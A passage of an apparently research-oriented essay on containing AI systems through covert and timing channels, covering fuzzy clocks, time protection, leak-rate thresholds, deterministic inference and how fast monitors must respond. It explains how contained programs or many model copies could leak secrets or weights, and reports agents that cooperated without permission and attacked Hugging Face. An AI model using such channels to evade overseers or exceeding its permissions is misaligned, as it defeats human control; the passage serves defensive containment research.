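The VAX security kernel project was cancelled, but cloud computing revived interest in fuzzy time. Cloud providers run different customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, often with software such as Xen. Most of this hardware uses x86 processors, which have a cycle counter that a program can read with a single instruction. On a fast chip, the counter advances several times per nanosecond. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) modified Xen so that the instruction returned a much coarser value, and tested how coarse it could get while the system remained usable. They left open which other fine timers a hostile virtual machine might find, what kind of noise would hinder it most while affecting legitimate users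 least, and what timer resolution a cache side channel needs.

It is hard to know in advance how much clock degradation software can tolerate. According to Xen's documentation, predicting every way a program might fail if the counter runs backwards or suddenly changes speed can be very difficult, or even impossible for old programs. Xen 4.0 therefore treats any program that uses the counter as sensitive to such changes unless someone has shown otherwise.

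*On-Demand Time Blurring to Support Side-Channel Defense* (Liu, Gao and Reiter, 2017) proposes coarsening the counter only when a virtual machine needs protection. The virtual machine requests a coarser counter before encrypting something and withdraws the request afterwards. While the request is active, Xen sets some of the counter's last binary digits to zero for every virtual machine on the computer. Each extra zeroed digit doubles the period, so the new period is always a multiple of the old one, as the theorem by Vasilikos and colleagues requires. On the 3.6-gigahertz processor in the tests, zeroing 8 digits gives a period of about 70 nanoseconds, and zeroing 14 gives about 4.6 microseconds (millionths of a second).

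They tested the method on two covert channels, one through the cache and one through the memory bus. With the full counter, the cache channel ran at 7,000 to 27,000 bits per second and the bus channel at about 250 to 8,400. As more digits were zeroed, the receiver's accuracy fell slowly, then abruptly, to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. The cache channel failed with fewer digits zeroed because it relies on smaller timing differences.

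Accuracy close to 50% can still leave a usable channel. By Shannon's formula for a noisy line, if 55% of the digits arrive correctly at 7,400 digits per second, the channel can carry about 53 bits per second, roughly the rate Trostle predicted for fuzzy time. At 51%, it can carry about 2. Liu and colleagues deliberately omitted error correction from their channels, so their results show how well the receiver read individual digits, not how much a determined pair of programs could communicate.

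Encryption ran at most a few per cent slower, even with 24 digits zeroed, and coarsening the counter on demand sometimes had less overhead than keeping it coarse all the time. But the prototype repurposed a processor feature in a way that its designers admit isn't viable in practice, so a real version would need new hardware. Developers would also have to mark the sensitive parts of their programs. That suits an encryption library much better than a container whose overseers want to limit everything the system can learn about its machine, because those overseers have no particular moment at which to coarsen the clock.

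Web browsers face a similar problem because they run code from every site a person visits. Vasilikos and colleagues note that all the major browsers made their clocks coarser after the first side-channel attacks from web pages. Kohlbrenner and Shacham went further by adapting fuzzy time to Firefox. Their version, Fuzzyfox, divides the browser's main work into intervals separated by pauses, updates the clocks only during the pauses and delays outgoing web requests. They tested it with ticks from 0.5 to 100 milliseconds. They also designed Fermata, a more thorough browser that would queue every input and output operation so that they could prove the defence covered everything. They did not build it, partly because they didn't know whether it would work and partly because they wanted a defence that existing browsers could adopt.

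A safe clock period is hard to choose because it depends on the largest revealing delay on the machine, and a new processor can introduce a larger one than its predecessor had. *GATEBLEED* (2025) examines a server processor that saves power by switching off parts of its AI accelerator, a circuit for the arithmetic that neural networks use. The resulting delays reach 20,000 cycles. The paper reports that Chrome's timer has a resolution of 5 microseconds, 10,000 times coarser than the processor's half-nanosecond counter, but suppressing the timing channel these delays create would take a timer of 10 microseconds. That is about 200 times the 50-nanosecond gap between fast and slow reads in the earlier cache example.

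Some chip makers restrict timers in hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives Apple's M1 processor as an example.

### What repetition buys back

Averaging repeated readings shrinks random error at a predictable rate. Suppose each reading has an independent random error whose typical size, or standard deviation, is σ. The average of n readings then has a typical error of

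σ / √n

Cutting the error of an average in half takes four times as many readings, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Suppose a program has to detect a difference of 50 nanoseconds with a clock whose typical error is one microsecond. After 400 readings, the error of the average is 50 nanoseconds, about as large as the difference. If the clock's typical error is one millisecond, the same precision takes 400 million readings. A program that gets one reading every 20 milliseconds would need 8 seconds with the first clock and about three months with the second.

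Noise therefore increases the time a program needs to learn a fact from its clock readings. This can be a strong protection if the fact changes quickly or if the overseers end the run long before the program has enough readings. It is much weaker for a secret that stays the same for years, such as a web server's encryption key.

*PhotoFinish* (2026) explains that averaging on a rounded clock can't recover a difference that always rounds to the same value. If each read begins at the same point between two ticks and ends well before the next tick, a million measurements reveal no more than one. Averaging helps only if something varies between measurements, such as when the read starts. If reads start at random moments, longer reads are more likely to overlap a tick, so the share that do reveals how long the reads take.

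In the cache example, a 20-millisecond clock advanced during 2 or 4.5 reads in a million, depending on whether a neighbouring program had recently been active. Over four million reads at random moments, the clock would advance about 8 or 18 times. The program taking the readings could then tell the two cases apart about nine times in ten, if the neighbour's state was the same for every read. Renau similarly estimates in *Securing SoCs from Time Side Channels* that millions of repetitions would overcome a clock accurate to only one millisecond.

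Some activities can be identified without a fine clock. In *NVBleed* (2025), researchers used traffic counters on the links between graphics processors to identify which 3D character another user's program was displaying. When they limited the counters to one reading per second, the F1 score, which combines how many of the identifications were right with how many of the characters the method found, was still above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The researchers thought blocking all access to the counters would probably work as a defence.

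Researchers have also obtained finer timing from sources other than the official clock. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) reports a median resolution below one millisecond on Cloudflare Workers, a cloud service that freezes its timers while customers' code runs. Individual measurements still varied by half a millisecond to a few milliseconds.

### Removing the effect instead of blurring the clock

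Renau concluded that controlling the clock can't solve the problem, and that engineers should instead remove the differences in execution time that clocks reveal. Cock and colleagues reached a similar view by calculating the noise needed to suppress a channel that carries 12 bits per use. If the noise is unrelated to the signal, the amount needed grows without limit as the remaining capacity approaches zero. Cutting the capacity by more than a factor of ten takes enough noise to slow the whole system severely. Only 12 bits of noise would close the channel if the noise exactly opposed the signal, but adding such noise amounts to cancelling the signal.

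Gray had proposed a partial version of this for the shared bus. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit determines whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take turns in fixed time slots. When they take turns, one processor's traffic can't affect another's, so the channel carries no information. If they always compete, the channel's capacity is a little under 700 bits per second, and it falls almost in proportion as they take turns more often. Reducing it to ten bits per second would therefore require taking turns about 98% of the time. Unlike fuzzy time, this method lets designers calculate the trade-off exactly. They can also close the channel completely by making the processors always take turns, although each processor then gets only a fixed share of the bus.

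*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to most of the hardware that programs share. Operating systems already provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's memory. Time protection would similarly stop one program's activity from affecting how fast another runs. The researchers built it into seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Machine-checked proofs show that seL4 keeps programs' data separate, but they don't cover timing.

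The kernel divides the large caches among groups of programs by controlling which memory each group receives, because a given piece of memory can only occupy certain parts of the cache. It can't divide the small caches inside a processor core this way, so it empties them whenever it switches from one group to another. Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, so the kernel always waits for the longest time the operation could take to keep the delay from revealing this. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel, since otherwise one group's requests to the kernel would leave traces in the cache that another group could detect. The kernel also prevents one group from setting timers that interrupt another.

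To test the shared-kernel problem, Ge and colleagues built a covert channel in which the sender signalled through its choice of requests to the kernel. The channel carried 395 bits per second when they divided the caches but left the kernel shared. With full time protection, any remaining leak was below their tools' detection limit of a thousandth of a bit per use, or about half a bit per second. They also reproduced an attack that recovers an encryption key by monitoring the cache from another core. With time protection, the spying program could no longer detect any of its target's cache activity.

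On an Intel chip, the protection shrank a channel through a mid-sized cache from 2.7 bits per use to 0.05 but did not close it. Ge and colleagues traced most of the remaining leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a program will need next. The kernel had no practical way to erase the prefetcher's memory of past activity. In 2014, Cock and colleagues had found a similar limit on an ARM processor, where dividing the cache cut a channel from 2,400 bits per second to about 25. They also found that such defences had worked much better on processors a few generations older.

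With half the cache available to each group, the benchmark programs ran 3.4% slower on average on the Intel chip and 1.1% slower on an ARM chip. The worst slowdown was 11%. Stopping covert channels also requires running only one group at a time, because programs on different cores can still signal through the bus, and ordinary processors offer no way to divide it strictly. The slowdown figures don't include the effect of this restriction.

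Ge and colleagues argue that processor makers need to guarantee that an operating system can divide or reset everything that programs share. *Granite*, a later paper published in July 2026, presents a method for proving that a processor's design satisfies a precise contract about timing leaks. One such contract lets timing depend on the memory addresses a program uses, but not on most of the data it processes. A proof rules out unexpected timing channels in the design, but not those the contract permits.

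Time protection can close a channel while leaving programs an accurate clock, which a blurred clock generally can't do. The agent in the opening example could still measure whether its code had become faster. But time protection works only on effects that the kernel's designers know about and the hardware lets them control. Fuzzy time acts on the receiver's clocks, so it slows both known and undiscovered timing channels, though there is usually no precise figure for how much information still gets through.

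Time protection hides what other programs are doing, but it does not hide the hardware. With an accurate clock, a program could still measure the processor's speed and the size of its caches, which may be enough to identify the processor model. A coarse clock makes those measurements harder too. Renau also points out that a program with an accurate clock can send a request to another program and time the answer, however well the hardware separates them. He therefore recommends withholding a shared clock where possible, even on protected hardware. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny programs real time "except in extremely constrained scenarios", but a sealed machine with no network connection is much closer to such a scenario than a cloud server.

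## How slow a leak has to be

Most of the clock defences in the previous section slow a leak without stopping it, so overseers have to decide how much leakage they can accept. The US government had to make the same decision in the 1980s, when it began rating the security of computers that held classified information.

### The official thresholds

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), the standard that defined the A1 rating, classed any covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-rate, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It did not seem right to call a computer "secure" if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal normally displayed text.

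The Department considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Computers had many such channels deep in their design, and slowing them further could greatly reduce performance for legitimate users. But the Department also wanted systems, wherever possible, to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, which meant recording its use so that administrators could detect it and respond. A channel carrying half a bit per second was therefore usually acceptable, but the system was still supposed to be able to record its use where possible.

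The binding rules were narrower than this guideline. To earn a B2 rating, two steps below A1, a developer had to search for covert storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. The system also had to be able to record events that might involve those channels. The next rating up, B3, extended the search to timing channels, which a coarse clock slows.

Eight years later, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledged that the suggested limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". The right limit depends on what the computer is protecting, and the guide gives two very different examples.

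In one example, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits, and has a covert channel that carries 10,000 bits per second. That is a hundred times the official "high" rate, but it would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide treats this threat as negligible, partly because an audit would probably detect a leak that lasted so long.

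In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to escape the audit guideline, would leak a key in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before it had fully leaked. It also recommends letting administrators adjust the delays that slow a channel, since the designers cannot know how the computer will be used.

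### Short secrets and bulk data

The time needed to leak a secret is its size divided by the leak rate. The table compares 50 bits per second, the rate Trostle predicted for fuzzy time, with the official limit of 1 bit per second.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 50 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An encryption key | 256 | About 5 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| One megabyte | 8 million | About 44 hours | About 93 days |
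| One terabyte | 8 trillion | About 5,000 years | About 250,000 years |

Slowing a channel protects bulk data very well but does little for short secrets. A terabyte is safe at either rate, but an encryption key leaks within minutes even at the rate the Department considered acceptable. The same arithmetic applies whether a contained system sends the secret out or learns it by observing a neighbouring program.

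AI companies already rely on their models' size to help protect them from theft. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and 500 billion weights stored at two bytes each take up a terabyte. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun restricting how fast data could leave the computers that hold its models' weights. It hopes eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very hard for a thief to copy the weights before its security systems detect the theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing such limits in hardware, so that they hold even if nobody detects the theft. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. These limits apply to ordinary network connections, which carry far more than 50 bits per second, but they also work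 by making large amounts of data slow to copy.

### The small message criterion

A channel's capacity describes how fast it can carry information over the long run, so it can be a poor guide to how much leaks in the first few seconds. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) made this problem precise for short secrets.

They illustrated this with a channel that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in total, so the average rate is

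n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is exactly zero. Yet it delivers the first four bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 40 bits take about 35 years. The channel is useless for stealing a file, but it could easily leak a four-digit PIN, which is about 13 bits. Another example in the paper is a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, which also has zero capacity.

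Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion" to the capacity limit. It specifies the length of the message in bits (n), the time it takes to leak (τ) and the percentage of it that arrives correctly (ρ). For the eight-hour keys in the 1993 guide, overseers might require that no channel be able to leak 64 bits within eight hours with near-perfect accuracy. A channel of 0.1 bits per second fails that test and one of 0.002 passes. The criterion includes accuracy because errors damage some messages more than others. A photograph with 5% of its digits wrong may still be recognisable, but a key with that many errors doesn't work, although it may make the right key easier to guess.

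Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend particular values but expected overseers to tighten the criterion for more sensitive messages. A later survey, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would. It also challenges capacity as the standard measure.

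They thought such a criterion was necessary because practical high-security systems would never be entirely free of covert channels. Suppose a low-security program sends a record to a high-security one. The sender needs an acknowledgement to determine whether to resend the record, but the high-security program can signal to the sender by varying how long the acknowledgement takes. Their remedy, the "pump", sits between the two programs. It stores the record and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on the high-security program's recent response times. They reported that the pump makes even a very short covert message difficult to send quickly, with little loss of performance.

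### Many copies

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, so a leak limit that seems strict enough for one copy may let too much out across all of them. The National Computer Security Center advised adding up the rates of covert channels that operate in parallel, though the 1985 criteria did not require developers to consider this.

Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had cooperated without permission over several days in July 2026. If 1,200 copies each had their own channel carrying 1 bit per second, they could together leak 1,200 bits per second, twelve times the rate that the Department of Defense considered high. They could leak a megabyte in less than two hours, while a single copy would need 93 days. To keep the total at 1 bit per second,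 overseers would have to limit each copy to one bit every 20 minutes.

Copies can pool measurements as well. In the earlier example of a clock with a typical error of one millisecond, a program needed about three months of readings to detect a 50-nanosecond difference. If 1,200 copies could each measure the same difference independently and combine their results, they would need less than two hours. This is a worst case, because copies on different machines have different neighbours and often won't be measuring the same thing, while copies that share one channel have to share its capacity. The copies also need a way to combine their results, so overseers can prevent much of the gain by keeping them from communicating.

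### What a few bits are worth

How long information takes to leak can be a poor guide to the harm it does. At 1 bit per second, the 50-bit password in Wentworth's example would leak in 50 seconds, and it unlocks a million-bit message. In the satellite example, the 1993 guide points out that information about where the images came from may be more sensitive than the images, and suggests that only trusted software should process that information.

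*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), named after a smaller and a larger Anthropic model, reports that a weaker language model can improve greatly with about ten bits of help from a stronger one. The paper proposes using this for security. The strongest model would only answer questions from a weaker "gateway" model, within a strict limit on bits, and the gateway would write the full text that users see. Very little data would then have to leave the strongest model's computers, so overseers could set a much tighter limit on outgoing data to guard against theft of its weights. However, the same result is a reason to worry about leaks, because a receiver that already knows a lot may need only a few bits to do something it could not do before.

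### Buying time

Even if no limit is low enough to make every secret safe, a slower leak may give people time to respond. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND argue that even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits. The safeguards could be imperfect, as long as they "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions often enough for people to respond.

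Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with an AI that tries to intercept a message between two people. As the AI in the example is given more powerful abilities, the two people add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and finally encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. With each defence, the AI needs more effort and is more likely to be noticed. The AI might instead persuade someone to help it, but persuasion can fail and can alert the defenders, and requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

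Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards, and that an AI may need very little bandwidth to do harm. They also object that the proposal depends on AI improving slowly, since defenders would have to keep re-evaluating their security, which could take years. The bandwidth objection is right for short secrets, as the table shows, but much weaker for a terabyte of weights. The speed objection is harder to answer, because an AI can also outpace the people watching it within a single run.

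OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the attack ran from July 9 to 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face computer clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until July 20, eleven days after the attack began.

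Hugging Face's defenders did better, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts security alerts brought the attack to light. The company then used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. By the time OpenAI asked for help revoking the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. Monitors can therefore keep up better if they are automated too, though someone still has to decide what to do about an alert.

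### What a monitor has to do in the time gained

A delay helps only if the monitor can notice the leak, identify the system responsible and respond before the damaging part of the secret has got through. If n is the number of bits that would do the damage and R is the total leak rate, the overseers need

T_notice + T_identify + T_respond < n / R

For a 256-bit key leaking at 1 bit per second, the right-hand side is 256 seconds. An automatic monitor with the authority to pause the system might respond in that time, but a team that has to meet first would not. Overseers who took eleven days, as OpenAI did, would have to limit the leak to about one bit per hour. The real deadline is somewhat earlier, because a thief can guess the last part of the key. With 30 bits missing, about a billion possibilities remain, which a computer can often search quickly.

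Noticing the leak may be the hardest step. The National Computer Security Center found that covert channels often rely on the same operations as ordinary programs, so an audit can miss real leaks and raise false alarms. The Center considered auditing impractical for some timing channels. Even when an audit finds a leak, the log generally can't show what got out, because the sender may have encrypted it. For AI systems, overseers also lack agreed warning signs. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. Replaying a recorded computation exactly may help investigators, but only after the secret has leaked.

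Overseers can avoid some of this difficulty by replacing secrets on a schedule, whether or not they have noticed a leak. If they replace a 256-bit key every hour, a channel slower than about 0.07 bits per second can't deliver the whole key before it expires. This works for keys and passwords that protect access to a live system, but not for the key to an encrypted file the thief has already copied, or for facts the overseers can't change, such as the machine's design.

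## Removing clocks and uncontrolled randomness

Overseers can try to remove what a leak depends on instead of slowing it. A program has far less to measure if it has no clock and no random numbers except those its overseers can reproduce. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) requires an explicit seed for all randomness so that researchers can repeat a test. They should be able to add code that records what the system does, then run the system again on the same inputs and get the same result.

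### Making a run repeatable

A running program's state at any moment is the contents of its memory and its position in the code. Each instruction turns this state into the next one by a fixed rule. Execution is therefore deterministic, meaning that two runs that start in the same state and receive the same inputs pass through the same states and produce the same output.

Ordinary programs are not deterministic when an instruction's result depends on something outside the program's state. Clock readings and the arrival times of network messages differ from one run to the next. In a race condition, two processors write to the same place in memory and the final value depends on which one writes last. Overseers can remove these sources of variation, replace them with values that the program's state determines, or record the values and replay them in a later run. *The AGI Containment Problem*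 mentions race conditions because a system could extract random numbers from them even without an official source of randomness.

A program can have repeatable random numbers because a pseudo-random generator computes each number from the one before. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, called the seed, its output always begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Real generators use far larger numbers and better formulas, but they also produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed. A million numbers generated from a 64-bit seed carry at most 64 bits of information, all chosen by the overseers, whereas a physical source supplies new bits with every request.

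For a language model, having no random numbers is quite different from having seeded ones. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Random numbers let it choose in proportion to those probabilities; without them, it can only follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method of choosing with random numbers. Suppose "red" has a probability of 50%, "blue" 30% and "green" 20%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks red below 0.5, blue from 0.5 to 0.8 and green above that, so a draw of 0.62 gives blue. The same seed always gives the same draw, and a different seed can give a different answer, so overseers can reproduce each run without losing variety in the model's answers.

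### What a program can learn from the inside

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that deterministic execution can do much more than make tests repeatable. He accepts the common view that nobody can completely stop a computer from leaking information to an outside observer, who can use any physical means available, such as a microphone, an accurate clock or a magnetic sensor. But a program inside the computer can't use physics in this way if it only computes a mathematical function. The function has the same result on any machine that computes it correctly, so the result can't depend on the particular machine or the room it stands in.

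The argument is easy to state in Shannon's terms. Let D be the program's inputs, including its code and seed, let Y be everything it computes, and let W be the facts about its surroundings. Since D completely determines Y, no uncertainty about Y remains for anyone who knows D, and learning W can't reduce it further:

I(W; Y | D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | D, W) = 0 − 0 = 0

The program can therefore learn about its surroundings only from D. Dalrymple says it could learn at most that whoever is running it has a certain amount of computing power, and he is unsure about even that.

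Dalrymple attaches two conditions. The first is a sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network or randomness. The second is training data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms worked differently. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet the second condition. Simulated collisions between randomly shaped objects come close, and he suggests them as a compromise that gives up some safety for more practical use. Large collections of web text are far from meeting it.

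He therefore claims only that careful developers could keep an AI built for a specific task from learning particular facts about, for example, virology or human psychology. Today's language models do not meet the condition on training data, just as they do not meet Chalmers's. The sandbox could still prevent such a model from learning anything about its machine during a run beyond what its prompt and training provide. The sandbox does not limit how the model's output affects the people who read it.

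### Rounding errors, memory faults and the charge of circularity

Readers objected that deterministic code can reveal what hardware it runs on, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding errors depend on the order of operations. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total can therefore reveal how the machine divided the work.

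Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic is such a natural choice that it reveals little about who built the computer, and that developers should filter out the few results that differ between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every design decision still reveals a few bits, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need. These bits do get through, but a fixed rounding rule gives the same result every time, so it can reveal how the hardware works but not what a neighbouring program is doing.

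Another objection was that real computers make mistakes. Cosmic rays, for example, can change bits in memory, and error correction reduces the problem without eliminating it. Dalrymple responded with an estimate. A US government study had found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is the rate multiplied by the time:

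- Low estimate: 0.2 × 1 million / 1 billion = 0.0002
- High estimate: 20 × 3 million / 1 billion = 0.06

Even on the high estimate, the chance of a training run without a single fault is about 94%.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports the figure for training time, estimating that training GPT-3 would take one graphics processor nearly 300 years, or about 2.6 million hours. But the fault rates look much too low. In a corrigendum to an earlier study of computer memory, Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) report 72 and 96 faults per billion hours for chips from two manufacturers, and a computer has many such chips. A simple error-correcting code would have failed on about a quarter of these faults, though a stronger one would have corrected them all.

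Records from AI training show an error rate about 170 times Dalrymple's highest figure. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, and memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct interrupted the work 72 times in 54 days, or about 21 million processor-hours. At that rate, a run the size of GPT-3's would have 3 to 10 interruptions.

An error that the hardware detects stops the run, so the model can learn little from it. Silent errors, where the hardware produces a wrong result without warning, matter more for his argument. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in the same period to silent errors, and that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's rate, a run the size of GPT-3's would have 0.3 to 0.8 silent errors, counting only those that someone noticed. *Training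 LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent errors in a job on about 32,000 processors. A large training run is therefore likely to have some faults.

Dalrymple's better reply was that bits changed by cosmic rays are about as random as bits can be, and no algorithm can turn them into facts about life on Earth. This argument doesn't depend on the fault rate. A follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), goes too far in concluding that side channels would then have zero probability of telling the AI anything. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy workloads can trigger hidden defects in weak hardware, so some faults depend on the machine's condition. *The AGI Containment Problem* also warns that a program can sometimes cause a hardware fault deliberately. The AI could learn a little about the machine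 from such faults, but almost nothing about virology.

One commenter called the argument circular because a program needs some nondeterminism to learn about its surroundings, so removing all of it obviously prevents learning. The commenter thought the hard part was removing it all, and suspected that any overlooked source could serve as a crude timer and reopen the known side channels. The first point is close to a tautology, but it is useful because it replaces an open-ended question about what a clever system could infer with the engineering question of whether any nondeterminism remains. People can partly test this by running the program twice, preferably on different machines, and comparing the results. A mismatch proves that some nondeterminism remains, but a match doesn't rule it out.

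Dalrymple's evidence that the engineering is feasible comes from blockchains, shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain. Some blockchains run small programs called smart contracts. Every computer has to get exactly the same result from a contract, or the computers would disagree about what the ledger contains. Dalrymple reports that developers adapted WebAssembly, a format for running code in browsers, to this requirement without much trouble. He also acknowledges that no standard sandbox is fully deterministic and that AI would take more work because it relies on many processors working in parallel.

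### Deterland

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) presents the most complete test of a deterministic container for ordinary software. Deterland is built to run virtual machines in the cloud, and these guests can run Linux and existing applications without changes. Their clocks show an artificial time that advances with each instruction they execute. The fast and slow reads in the earlier cache example would each count as one instruction, so the guest's clock would show no difference between them.

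The Intel processor in the tests could stop a guest after a given number of instructions, but it overshot by about 80 on average and by up to 250. Deterland therefore schedules the stop 250 instructions early and executes the remaining instructions one at a time.

A guest could still compare its artificial time with real time by exchanging messages with the outside, so Deterland controls when messages pass in and out. It divides real time into intervals, typically of one millisecond, and gives the guest a fixed number of instructions to complete in each. It holds the guest's output until the instructions are done, then releases it at the start of the next real interval. It delays incoming data in a similar way. An outside observer can learn from the timing only whether the guest finished on time, which is at most one bit per interval. If the overseers set the number of instructions low enough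 that the guest always finishes on time, the timing reveals nothing, but the processor is idle for much of each interval.

With one-millisecond intervals, the limit is 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate the US Department of Defense called high in 1985. Wu and Ford estimated the actual leak at about 100 bits per second and thought little of it would be sensitive. Intervals of 100 milliseconds lower the limit to 10 bits per second. These limits follow from Deterland's design, unlike the measured rates for fuzzy time, so a better-designed pair of programs can't exceed them as long as Deterland works correctly.

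The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program has to wait for a disk or network, because each exchange takes two or three extra intervals. With one-millisecond intervals, programs that mostly compute ran at nearly normal speed, apart from an overhead of about 30% for counting instructions exactly. Wu and Ford think better hardware could remove that overhead. Network traffic fell by up to half and database performance by up to 60%. Programs that wait for each disk operation before starting the next ran ten times slower, and they almost stopped when the intervals exceeded 10 milliseconds.

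An agent programming on a sealed machine would avoid most of the network delays. But Deterland gives each guest only one virtual processor and no direct access to hardware. It could run many of the programs an agent writes, though it could hardly run the language model itself, which needs graphics processors.

### Making language models repeatable

Until recently, language models gave varying answers even when their operators turned off random choice. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model that always picked the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

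The main cause is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the graphics processor divides up its additions, and adding in a different order leads to different rounding. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect, although there the software caused it, not the batch. At the 280th step of an answer, the score of one token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead of it. Every later token builds on the earlier ones, so the answers diverged from there.

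A busy server is therefore an unintended input channel for a contained system. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or workload. *Quantamination* (2026) found that under one configuration a request's output could reveal the contents of other requests in its batch, though a setting already standard on many servers prevents this.

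Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. This is slower, because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the slowdown, added a seed for each request and extended the method to training, where two separate runs produced identical results. It still recommended the slower mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that the method slows all requests, even when only some need repeatable answers. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%.

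Later methods keep the faster arithmetic and control the batch instead. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone and then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues let prompts share a batch but fix its size and layout.

| Work | Reported cost of repeatable output | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers | The same server software in normal mode |
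| LMSYS | 34% more time on average | The same server software in normal mode |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one step | Normal mode, in one example |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.5–0.8% more time | Standard batching in PyTorch, a general AI library |

These figures come from different models and hardware, and Qi and colleagues compared their method with a general library, not with the normal mode of specialised server software. Their guarantee holds only while the batch size, hardware and software stay the same. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't extend across different kinds of hardware. Qi and colleagues found that one widely used component gave varying answers to a prompt processed alone, so fixing the batch does not always make answers repeatable. Dalrymple predicted that AI developers could enforce determinism with no noticeable loss of speed. The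 2025 results contradict this prediction, and the 2026 results come close to it, but under narrower conditions.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes all deterministic inference, arguing that variability is essential to language models. This objection is reasonable when the model always chooses the most probable token, but weaker for seeded sampling, which still gives varied answers when the seed varies.

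### What replay shows a monitor

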